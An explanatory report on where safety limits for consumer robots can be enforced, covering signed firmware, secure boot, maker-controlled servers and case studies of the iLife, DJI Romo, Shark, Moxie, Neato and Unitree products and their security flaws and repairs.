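# Enforcing Safety Limits on Consumer Robots Whose Software the Owner Cannot Control

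## Who controls a home robot's software, and where a limit can be enforced

A consumer robot is a machine for private households that senses its surroundings and moves by itself. Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are the common kinds, while small companion robots and humanoids are newer. Most of these machines run software that the owner did not write and cannot change. The maker, the company that sells the robot and signs its software, can replace that software over the network, usually without any action by the owner. On some models, an AI supplier or a remote operator also influences what the robot does.

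A safety limit is a condition that the robot must never break, such as a top speed, a maximum contact force or a forbidden action. On an ordinary appliance, the limit is built into the hardware, like the guard on a lawn mower. On a robot, it may be a number in a settings file or a behavior that a neural network learned in training, and a software update can change either. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on where it is implemented and who can change it there.

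### The market in 2026

Few humanoid robots are in homes so far. The market research firm IDC (2026) estimated that more than 18,000 shipped in 2025, and that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Household service had a very small share, according to *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门* (吴, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the vacuum maker Ecovacs, expects humanoids to enter homes in three years on an optimistic view and five on a pessimistic one (吴, 2026).

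Humanoid robot shipments have risen steeply in 2026, though the counts differ. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 units worldwide, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figure of nearly 25,000, and 吴 cites a Chinese Institute of Electronics count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may differ partly because the organizations define "humanoid" differently. The most recent total, which the industry site HumanoidMegaHub attributes to Counterpoint Research, is more than 38,000 units in the first nine months.

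Some humanoid robots now sell for less than $5,000. Sacra's *Unitree Pricing Pressures Leju AELOS* lists the Chinese company Unitree's R1 Air at $4,900 and its R1 at $5,900. In April, Unitree released a two-armed model starting at $3,930, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). Shoppers can buy the R1 and the larger G1 at the Shanghai store described in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Unitree Robotics opens first Asia store in Shanghai* (2026). Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reports that NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries to American homes due in late 2026. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, claims 11,000 orders for its first full-size consumer humanoid before delivering any, according to TechNode's *UBTECH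 unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026).

### From the AI model to the motor

*Introducing Helix 02*, from Figure, a Californian company developing humanoids for homes, describes how three neural networks turn a request such as "load the dishwasher" into movement. System 2 interprets the camera images and the spoken request and produces a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter, which it passes on as a list of numbers rather than a sentence. System 1 combines the goal with signals from the cameras, fingertip sensors and joints, and outputs a target for every joint in the body 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets, and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. At each joint, a motor controller, which is a small circuit with its own software, then turns the command into electric current.

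These rates matter for safety. In the earlier version, described in Figure's *Helix*, System 2 ran on the robot at 7 to 9 cycles a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 11 to 14 centimetres in one of those cycles, 5 millimetres between two outputs of System 1, and 1 millimetre between two outputs of System 0. A check on the goals can refuse a forbidden task, but it comes too late to stop an arm that is already swinging. Guardrails on text can also let through a harmless sentence that leads to a harmful motion. *From bits to atoms*, a survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of safety in robots with learned behaviour, notes that such guardrails do not verify whether an action respects the physical constraints of the body and the room.

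System 0 also replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In such code, an engineer can point to the line that caps a joint's speed and an inspector can test it, but a network of ten million parameters has no such line. Figure trained System 0 in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and writes that it executes every motion safely. That claim describes learned behaviour, and Figure's account gives no fixed bound on speed or force. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's newer model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A failed chore is not necessarily dangerous, but the result gives an idea of how much a learned controller's performance still varies from one home to the next.

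Unitree's G1 is the better example for the computers beneath the AI, because Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security firm Alias Robotics took one apart. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a Linux computer in the chest on which one master program starts all the others in a fixed order. The update services start first and the main motion controller starts in the last group, so the maker's channel for replacing software is running before the program that moves the legs. The robot also connects to a phone app and to cloud servers, and its update service stays connected to a server outside the home.

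The owner controls little of a home robot's software. Even the developer edition of the G1 has one computer for motion control, which Weston Robot's documentation marks "Not accessible to public", and a second for the buyer's own programs. Other companies may control more of the software than the owner does. According to 1X, NEO's motion model runs on an Nvidia computer in the robot, while The Robot Report notes that its voice control relies on a language model elsewhere. In October 2026, a human operator in a virtual-reality headset was still steering NEO, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

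| Part of the chain | Who changes it in normal use | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Goals (language and vision model) | Maker; AI supplier, if the maker rents the model | Anyone who speaks to the robot can sway the goals without touching the model |
| Joint targets and balance | Maker, by update; remote operator, while connected | Intruder who controls the onboard computer |
| Operating system and update service | Maker | Intruder; skilled owner |
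| Motor controllers | Maker or motor supplier | Intruder or owner who reaches the internal wiring |
| Motors, gears, covers | Nobody from a distance | Owner with tools |

### Three dangers with different remedies

A limit can fail because the maker ships unsafe behaviour. The maker may have tested an update poorly, deliberately traded caution for speed, or used an AI supplier's model that the supplier then changed. Every robot of that type then receives the fault through an authorised channel. This kind of failure also includes an operator misusing authorised access, because the maker granted that access.

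It can also fail because an outsider takes control. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can join the robot's internal message system and send a false speed command straight to the motors. The command bypasses the AI, so training the AI better doesn't prevent the attack. Their survey also describes how an attacker can use the update channel or the training data to plant behaviour that appears only much later.

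Finally, the owner may remove the limit. Some will do so to make the robot faster or stronger. Others will modify the robot for reasons many people would share, such as to repair it or keep it working after its maker has gone out of business, and will remove the limit as a side effect.

The remedies conflict. Locking the software keeps out both intruders and owners, so only the maker can correct its own mistakes. By contrast, the San Francisco start-up Nori sells a household robot, the A3, for $1,688 and lets buyers customise it, as reported by Ghoshal (2026) in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*. An owner with that freedom can repair a bad update but can also delete a speed cap. Fast updates carry a risk too, because a channel that can deliver a security fix within a day can deliver an untested motion controller just as quickly.

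Research has covered the three dangers unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which deal with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and surviving falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards. Feng and colleagues find that standards are still being developed for hazards that arise from a robot's own decisions rather than from broken parts.

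### Firmware, signatures and safety functions

Firmware is the software stored on the robot that starts it and runs its hardware. An over-the-air update changes the firmware or other software over a network. Makers use digital signatures to stop strangers from sending such updates.

A signed update relies on two matching keys. The maker keeps the private key *k* secret and builds the public key *K* into every robot. To sign an update file *u*, the maker computes a hash *H(u)*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and then the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *H(u)*). The robot receives *u* and *s*, computes the hash again, and installs the file only if Verify(*K*, *H(u)*, *s*) succeeds. Without *k*, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes. In a careful design, the robot also stores a version counter and refuses older files, because an old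 update with a known security hole still carries a valid signature.

Secure boot applies the same check each time the robot starts. The factory burns a fingerprint of the trusted key into the processor, which also contains a small program that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and, if the maker has extended the chain that far, the motion controller and the AI model's parameters. Anything outside the chain can still be changed. Secure boot also doesn't stop an intruder who exploits a bug in a running program, because the stored files it checks stay intact.

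Both mechanisms establish where software came from but not whether it is safe. If the maker signs an update that doubles the arm's speed, every robot will accept it.

A safety function is a part of the control system that acts directly on the robot's behaviour and whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop or a monitor that cuts motor power above a certain speed. Engineers start with the hazard, decide how reliable the function must be, and design it to match, often with duplicate circuits separate from the main computer. The general standard for this work, IEC 61508, grades functions by safety integrity level. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means less than one dangerous random failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate this rate for a relay or a speed sensor, but it is much harder to estimate for a neural network, whose errors depend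 on its surroundings.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product and the law, either the maker alone or an outside body carries it out. The assessment covers one version of the robot, which is a problem when the software changes every few weeks. Under European law, a change after sale that is large enough to count as a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

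### Seven places to enforce a limit

The *hardware* enforces a limit most firmly. A motor too weak to crush a finger cannot do so whatever the software commands, and an emergency stop that physically breaks the power circuit works even on a hijacked robot. Feng and colleagues call this physical layer the last line of defence. The maker and its parts suppliers set these limits at the design stage, and only an owner with tools can undo them later. Such limits also make a robot less useful, because one that cannot hurt anyone may be unable to lift a full pot. Tightening a hardware limit after sale requires a recall.

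At *start-up*, whoever controls the key that the processor trusts decides which software can run. That is normally the maker, though a maker could let owners add their own key. The robot can then block any software from which someone has removed the limit.

The maker also controls the *update*, because it holds the signing key. An AI supplier has some control too when it can change or withdraw its model. A regulator has no key and must act through orders to the maker. The owner can only decline the update, on robots that allow it, and doing so also means missing security fixes.

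During *operation*, several parties can act at the same time. The maker can install a safety filter, a program that checks each motion command and alters it as little as needed to keep the robot within its limits. An AI supplier can make its model refuse certain requests, a remote operator can stop the machine, and the owner can switch it off. A maker or supplier with a server connection can also withhold service from a robot whose software it does not trust, provided it can find out what the robot is running.

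The *home network* is the one place where the owner has control without changing the robot's software. A router can block the robot's access to outside servers or to other devices in the house. But commands between the robot's own computers and motors do not pass through the router, the router cannot read encrypted traffic, and the robot can bypass it over Bluetooth or a mobile connection. Blocking the servers may also disable functions that run on them, such as voice control.

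At the point of *sale*, public authorities can demand a conformity assessment or keep a product off the market, and retailers can decline to stock it. This is the first point on the list where someone outside the supply chain can examine the maker's choices and reject them. However, it comes before the robot has been used in a real household, and a sales ban alone does not change the robots people already own.

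*Liability* applies after an injury, when courts decide who pays. Insurers may set conditions in advance to avoid paying. The prospect of damages gives a solvent maker a reason to test its updates, but it has little effect on an anonymous intruder or a bankrupt company. A claimant may also have to show which software moved the robot's arm and who sent it, and the maker may be the only party with the relevant records.

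## Vacuums and a companion robot that depend on the maker's servers

Owners can sometimes access a robot's records too. One owner found them inside his $300 iLife A11 vacuum cleaner after it stopped working for no visible reason. His case is a good test of what one skilled owner can do against a maker that runs the servers.

### The iLife A11

In 2025 an engineer named Harishankar described monitoring the network traffic of his A11 vacuum, which was constantly sending logs and other usage data, known as telemetry, to its maker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, he had not agreed to this, so he blocked the telemetry servers on his home network. He left open the servers that supply firmware and over-the-air updates. The vacuum worked for a while and then stopped turning on.

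Harishankar sent the vacuum to the service centre several times. The technicians switched it on, found nothing wrong and sent it back, and it ran at his home for a few days before failing again. Eventually the centre stopped accepting it, saying it was out of warranty. Harishankar then took the vacuum apart. A debugging interface with no password gave him full control of its computer. He found a command in the logs whose timestamp matched the moment the vacuum had stopped. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it worked again.

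The matching time and the recovery are good evidence that this command stopped the vacuum, but much weaker evidence of who sent it and why. Harishankar left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement of 'compliance'". Tom's Hardware writes that the maker disabled the vacuum because he had blocked its data collection. The failed repairs fit that explanation, since the technicians reset the firmware, which removed the command, and then tested the vacuum on a network that blocked nothing. But they would also fit an automatic rule that disables any unit after several days without telemetry. A trial at home with the telemetry servers unblocked would have shown more directly whether the block triggered the command, but Tom's Hardware mentions no such trial. It also printed no reply from iLife.

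Blocking the data servers did not give Harishankar control of his vacuum. If the shutdown command came from outside, it came through a connection he had left open. He recovered the vacuum only because iLife had secured it badly, and anyone else with physical access could have used the same interface. If the vacuum had had secure boot and a locked interface, he would probably have had to throw it away. He now runs it offline with his own hardware and scripts.

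### What an owner can enforce alone

Owners have four main ways to limit what outsiders can do to a vacuum. Valetudo, the last in the table, is free software that owners install on the robot so it runs without the maker's cloud.

| Measure | What it protects | Safety updates it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the data servers | Maps and usage logs | None, if the update servers stay open and the robot keeps working |
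| Separate home network | Computers and phones in the house, if an intruder takes over the robot | None |
| Never connecting the robot | The robot, against attacks through the internet | All that arrive over the network |
| Valetudo | Maps and everyday control | The maker's automatic updates; the owner has to look out for fixes |

Harishankar had a good reason to leave the update servers unblocked. Many flaws are in the robot's own firmware, and only an update removes them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes flaws that could let an attacker send malicious updates to seven Ecovacs models or series. The advisory lists the first safe firmware version for each, but an owner who blocks all traffic stays on an unsafe version.

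Owners who update by hand depend on accurate advice. In September 2026 CISA told owners of two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later, because outsiders could run commands on older versions. On 27 October the agency corrected the version numbers to 1.4.6 for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). Until then, X10 Pro owners with a version between 1.6.4 and 3.1.36 had reason to think, wrongly, that their vacuums were safe.

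Of the four measures, a separate network causes the owner to miss the fewest updates. Harishankar recommends it for all connected household devices. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives British households the same advice and also recommends keeping firmware up to date. A separate network can be inconvenient, as one reader of Tom's Hardware found that devices on one responded slowly or not at all. It also does not stop commands from the maker's servers, which reach the robot on any network with internet access.

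Keeping a vacuum offline stops such commands, but someone nearby might still reach it over a local wireless link. CISA notes that the Ecovacs vacuums and their base stations communicate over an insecure Wi-Fi network.

Valetudo gives the owner the most control but requires the most skill. In Garbi's thread *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, one owner runs Valetudo on one vacuum but has never connected a second to the internet because they lack the skill and time to unlock it. Another participant advises checking Valetudo's list of supported devices before buying and warns that installation is harder on some models than others.

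The owner cannot learn from any of the four measures whether the maker's next update will keep a speed limit in place. That uncertainty hardly matters with a vacuum but would matter with a humanoid robot.

### Flaws in the DJI Romo and Shark services

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a game controller to steer his new DJI Romo, a vacuum that costs around $2,000. He used an AI coding assistant to write an app that connected to DJI's servers. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026) adds that DJI's portable battery stations, which used the same system, also showed up.

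DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the fault in an internal review in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. It issued fixes on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners. DroneXL, citing The Verge, reports that a DJI spokesperson called the flaw fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending data. The first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers. At least one other flaw was still open on 17 February, and DJI promised to fix it within weeks. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

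The Shark flaw involved far more robots. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum also gave access to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Anyone with one of these certificates could run commands on those vacuums with full administrative rights and, depending on the model, see camera images, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers within reach in a single region, and 673,816 of those vacuums answered a harmless probe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

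SharkNinja, the maker, took 141 days to fix the flaw after tokay0 first reported it on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March and on 3 July promised to provide a completion date by 10 July, but according to tokay0 it never did. He published his findings on 13 July, and SharkNinja fixed the flaw a week later, on 20 July. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) gives the same date for the fix. As with the Romo, the maker made the change on its servers, so owners had nothing to install.

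In both flaws, the servers authenticated a caller as a genuine customer or robot but failed to check which robots that caller was authorised to control. Owners could not have corrected this at home, short of disconnecting the vacuum. In the Shark case, a separate network for the vacuum would have reduced the damage, because a stolen Wi-Fi password would have opened only that network.

Signed updates and secure boot would not have stopped these commands either, because they came through the maker's own channel, from which the robot accepts commands. With full administrative rights, an intruder could change a speed limit in a settings file as easily as read a map. DJI lists three cybersecurity certifications that the Romo had already obtained, but they gave no protection because the fault was in the server behind the vacuum. DJI has since had the testing company TÜV SÜD attack a newer model,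 the Romo P2, and its app. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the testers found no flaw of medium or higher risk. DJI has also announced a mode in which the vacuum processes its video and maps locally, which would keep some of the data off the servers.

A hijacked vacuum can spy on a household but is unlikely to hurt anyone, while a hijacked lawn mower can cause serious injury. In May 2026 the journalist Sean Hollister reported that a hacker had run him over with a Yarbo mower and that outsiders could easily hijack thousands of these bladed machines. Yarbo then published a detailed pledge to fix them, as Hollister writes in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*.

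Many robot flaws may never be fixed. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of such flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only about half of the robot-specific entries (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but this rating does not describe actual attacks.

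### Moxie

Moxie was an $800 companion robot for children aged 5 to 10. Its maker, the American start-up Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told parents that Moxie would lose all its interactive and learning functions once the company's servers stopped. The parents' app, repairs and warranties would end too. Embodied offered no refunds, and families who had bought the robot on credit had to settle what they still owed with their lenders. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice.

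Moxie depended on Embodied's servers more than its early publicity suggested. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, Embodied said that 90% of processing took place on the robot. But the rest included essential functions, such as speech processing.

In the FAQ, Embodied ruled out running Moxie without the cloud and wrote that its services "cannot be replicated locally". Former engineers soon produced a partial replacement, OpenMoxie, which runs on a home computer instead of Embodied's servers. It works only if the robot has the last update, version 24.10.803. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install that update before the servers closed, no later than 30 January 2025. Embodied had warned that robots could not be updated after that, Slashdot reported. Second-hand buyers still have to check the version number, because a Moxie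 without the update "might be a brick", according to the owners' forum post *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*.

The replacement restores only some of Moxie's original functions. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, lists daily missions, reading and exercise among the activities that work, but several newer activities and the parents' app are missing. The owner needs some technical confidence and a paid account with OpenAI, whose models now turn the child's speech into text and write the robot's replies. Moxie therefore still depends on a company's servers, although a programmer could in principle connect it to a different model.

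OpenMoxie also changed who decides what the robot may tell a child. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, had kept that decision for the company, telling IEEE Spectrum that "we don't want people just haphazardly putting content on the robot". With OpenMoxie, parents can remove activities and write conversations themselves. Embodied's content restrictions ended with its servers, leaving only the parents' judgement and the limits built into OpenAI's model. That may work well for many families, but nobody with a duty to the child, other than the parents, now checks the content.

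Embodied did not state publicly who would keep the keys for signing Moxie's firmware, or whether anyone would. In its release letter, the company disclaimed any duty to provide further updates or patches. A buyer of the company's assets might acquire the keys, but would also need a new way to deliver updates because the old servers are gone. The firmware has stayed as Embodied left it, and a security hole in it will probably stay open, so OpenMoxie's instructions ask for a reasonably secure home network with a firewall. OpenMoxie's developers can still improve the program on the home computer, because that program does not need Embodied's signature.

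The rescue depended on the maker, Embodied, which could still send an update when the company failed and had some engineers willing to write one that let the robot connect to a different server. After a sudden bankruptcy, an owner whose robot accepts only the maker's software cannot make that change.

### Neato and iRobot

Neato's vacuums lost less when their servers closed. The German company Vorwerk bought Neato Robotics in 2017, shut the business down in 2023 and promised to run its cloud service for another five years, taking over a team of 14 people in Milan to do so. On 6 October 2025, Vorwerk announced that it would end the service about three years early, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. The vacuums still clean when someone presses the start button, but the app, schedules and maps are gone. Neato's link to Home Assistant, a popular program for controlling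 home devices, also stopped working because it ran through the maker's cloud, according to Home Assistant's *Neato cloud is about to be disabled* (2025).

Owners also lost a limit they had set themselves. Vacuum Wars lists no-go zones, which are areas on the map that the vacuum must not enter, among the functions that ended with the cloud. A household might use one to protect a pet's water bowl or a play area. The robot can still move as freely as before, but its no-go zones depended on a server in another country. Over-the-air updates ended at the same time.

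Vorwerk gave security as its reason for the shutdown. Bonifield's *Neato's cloud is shutting down, leaving its robovacs stuck in manual mode* reproduces a statement in which a spokesperson argued that running the outdated systems would expose customers to risks the company could not justify. The Romo and Shark flaws make this a serious argument, because shutting down a server prevents attackers from using it to hijack a fleet. But it does not explain why owners could not run the service themselves. Vorwerk considered releasing parts of the software but decided against it for the time being, citing the work of separating the rights to the code, existing warranties, and technology shared with its other products. Nearly 4,700 people signed a petition asking the company to restore the cloud or publish the code.

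Vorwerk described the extended service as voluntary, but a legal support period would make at least the security updates compulsory. The question of continued support could soon affect many more households. iRobot, which makes the Roomba and held 42% of the American market for robot vacuums, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer, Picea. iRobot said existing products would not be affected (Fortune, 2025). If Picea did break up the company, Roombas should still clean, but without the app or cloud.

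### The maker's case for remote control

Fast repair is the best argument for letting makers keep this power. DJI closed the main hole in the Romo service for thousands of households in about two weeks, including households that never read a security notice. Moxie's last update, by contrast, had to reach each robot before a deadline, which some owners evidently missed. SharkNinja could also repair its service centrally, but it left the flaw open for months. Makers also need a reason to act quickly, and in SharkNinja's case the main pressure seems to have come from publication.

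Makers could also use remote control to recall a dangerous product. One reader of Tom's Hardware defended iLife by arguing that a maker that may be liable for injuries might want to monitor whether its robots operate safely, and might learn from ageing units which ones to disable before they fail. Another reader replied that the robot could do this monitoring without sending the data anywhere. DJI has defended the update function in one of its drone apps as serving a safety goal. If a heavy humanoid had a faulty arm controller, a remote stop could prevent injuries while the owners wait for a repair, and it would be hard to justify building a heavy humanoid without one.

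Theft is a simpler case because the owner asks for the lock. The maker's ability to lock stolen robots also makes them less attractive to steal. The command may be identical to the one in Harishankar's log, but here it carries out the owner's request, so a maker could require the owner's confirmation before locking a robot as stolen.

None of these arguments justifies what happened to the A11. If the command was a safety measure, Harishankar should have received a warning and a reason, and the service technicians should have known to check for the command. Instead, they returned a vacuum that would stop again within days. A maker can keep a remote stop for emergencies and still show the reason on the robot or in the app, record the command where the owner can read it, and explain how to restart the machine. It can also store limits such as no-go zones on the robot so that they still work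 when the server is down.

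## Unitree's robots, 2025 to 2026: security flaws and the maker's updates

A safety limit stored on a robot is reliable only if outsiders cannot change the robot's software. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the low-cost R1 and G1 humanoids, has had to repair several flaws that allowed such changes. Between March 2025 and August 2026, security researchers made three major disclosures, about a remote-access service on the Go1 robot dog, a wireless flaw in four models, and two flaws in the G1 EDU, the developer edition of the G1. Over that period Unitree went from ignoring researchers to paying them, but owners still have few ways to check its repairs.

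Researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are cheap and easy to buy, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The number of known flaws therefore does not show that these robots are less secure than others.

### The Go1's remote-access service

Unitree released the Go1 in 2021 and had discontinued it about two years before the disclosure. Every version came with a program that connected the dog to CloudSail, a remote-access platform from another Chinese company, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*. Unitree did not mention the program in the dog's documentation or ask owners to opt in or out, according to the advisory *CVE-2025-2894*. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

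Two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, discovered the service while tinkering with their own Go1s. Outsiders could use it to locate the dogs and watch live video from any that were online. They could also take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the default password, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. Dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. The connection also exposed the network the dog was using, which put a household's other devices at risk.

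Unitree changed the service's management key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down on 29 March, according to the company's statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, dates the catalogue entry to 28 March. Unitree evidently knew of the problem before the entry appeared, but it did not say when it first received a report.

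In the statement, Unitree accepted that the Go1 had a vulnerability but denied that it was a backdoor, a hidden way in that the maker leaves on purpose. The service was meant to let customers operate the dog remotely. Unitree blamed hackers for illegally obtaining the key, which the cloud provider had issued and stored. It said that very few dogs were online, because the Go1 is offline by default, and that anyone who logged in with the default password could see the program's files. Newer models had never used the service.

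This defence is partly persuasive, because a company planning to spy on its customers would probably have hidden the files better. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw intentional, but Makris told Axios that he could not rule out "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". But most owners never look through a robot's files, so leaving the program visible was no substitute for telling them about it. Unitree had also chosen a service in which one key gave access to every connected robot dog.

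The shutdown protected all Go1s without any action by their owners. Owners could not inspect the server to confirm the shutdown, but they could disable the program on the dog, as the catalogue entry recommended. This was possible only because Unitree had left the Go1's computer open to them.

### The wireless flaw in four models

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw, this time in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a Go2 or B2 robot dog, or of a G1 or H1 humanoid. Unitree had built the same secret key into every robot, and the setup program did not check its input properly. A hijacked robot could also take over others nearby without human help.

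The flaw affected so many models because all of Unitree's firmware comes from the same original code, according to MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1, Unitree's cheapest humanoid, to the list of robots that shared the key.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, though the article also mentions April. Unitree took two weeks to create an email address for security reports. It discussed a possible reward, made little progress on the flaw and stopped replying in July. The researchers disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 September, when the firmware was still vulnerable. Nine days later Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them "in the near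 future".

Unitree did not identify a patched version in the passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes. Owners could check their robot's version number against the catalogue entry, which lists Go2 versions up to 1.1.8 and G1 versions up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable. The entry has no version numbers for the H1 or B2, so owners of those models could not make this comparison. It also includes a CISA assessment from 30 September, which recorded a published demonstration but no real attacks.

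In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He did not think this was enough: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Makris warned that an intruder could also stop the robot from installing new firmware without the owner noticing. The maker's update would then fail on robots that had already been hacked.

### Bug bounties and the G1 EDU

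Unitree treated researchers better soon after this disclosure. On 29 October 2025 Olivier Laflamme and a colleague contacted the company about a flaw that let outsiders run their own programs on the Go2, and the company replied the next day. They soon found a second flaw. Unitree reproduced both in November and opened an official Security Response Center on 19 November. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, praises Unitree's security staff for responding promptly but thinks the company needs more of them.

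Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, almost four months after the first message. Laflamme and his colleague did not retest a fix that Unitree had reported in December. One of the two flaws will probably remain in the Go2's developer edition because of that edition's requirements.

In November 2025 someone at a Chinese security lab posted the researchers' confidential report on X, although the researchers had given the link only to Unitree. The post came down quickly, and the researchers believe it was an honest mistake. Still, a leak like this can give attackers a description of a flaw months before owners receive the update.

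Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and found two more flaws. Each gives an intruder full control of the computer that moves the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the one that works from the local network, and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the one that works from Bluetooth range without pairing. Both entries list firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. A hijacked G1 can pass the Bluetooth attack on to another, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. It is not clear whether the flaws affect Unitree's other models.

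According to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Laflamme writes that an intruder could use these flaws to switch off collision detection and other safety checks on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). He demonstrated control of the computer but not a collision.

Laflamme discovered the weakness in Unitree's cloud service in May 2026, and Unitree fixed it within about two months of his report. On 6 August the company paid him $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that his bounties totaled $6,700. He published his findings on 27 August and described the cooperation as close to ideal. Little more than a year earlier, Unitree had stopped answering Makris and Finisterre.

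### Repairs on the server and in the robot

Unitree could act quickly in 2026 because the Bluetooth attack relied on a mistake in its own cloud service. To set up a G1 EDU's Wi-Fi, the phone app needs a secret key from Unitree's server. The server checked that the request came from a genuine Unitree account but not that the account belonged to the robot's owner. The services for DJI Romo and Shark vacuums had the same kind of flaw.

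Unitree added the missing check between 1 July and 6 August. Owners did not have to install anything, and Laflamme confirmed that the change stopped his demonstration, but the flaws in the robots remained. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), anyone who had an account linked to the robot or had already obtained its key could still use the Bluetooth attack. The new check also did not fix the local-network flaw, which does not involve the server.

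Removing those flaws required new firmware. On 28 August, a day after Laflamme disclosed them, The Hacker News could not confirm from Unitree's guidance that a fixed version existed. According to Laflamme, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote on 4 December that this version reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it himself.

| Flaw | Where Unitree made the repair | What an owner could check |
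|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access (March 2025) | Server, by shutting it down | Whether the program on the dog is still active |
| Wireless flaw (September 2025) | Firmware | Version number, on the Go2 and G1 |
| Two Go2 flaws (February 2026) | Firmware 1.1.13, though one flaw will probably stay in the developer edition | Version number |
| G1 EDU, release of keys (July to August 2026) | Server | Nothing on the robot |
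| G1 EDU, flaws in the robot (September 2026) | Firmware 1.5.5.0 | Version number |

Firmware takes longer to fix partly because the maker needs time to test each change, since a mistake can make a walking robot fall. Each robot must then be on and connected to receive the update, so one stored for six months goes without any fixes released during that time.

Another Go2 flaw shows the risk of delaying updates. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes a critical flaw in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, published on 24 October 2026, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks. Owners who had installed version 1.1.13 in February were already running newer firmware than the versions listed.

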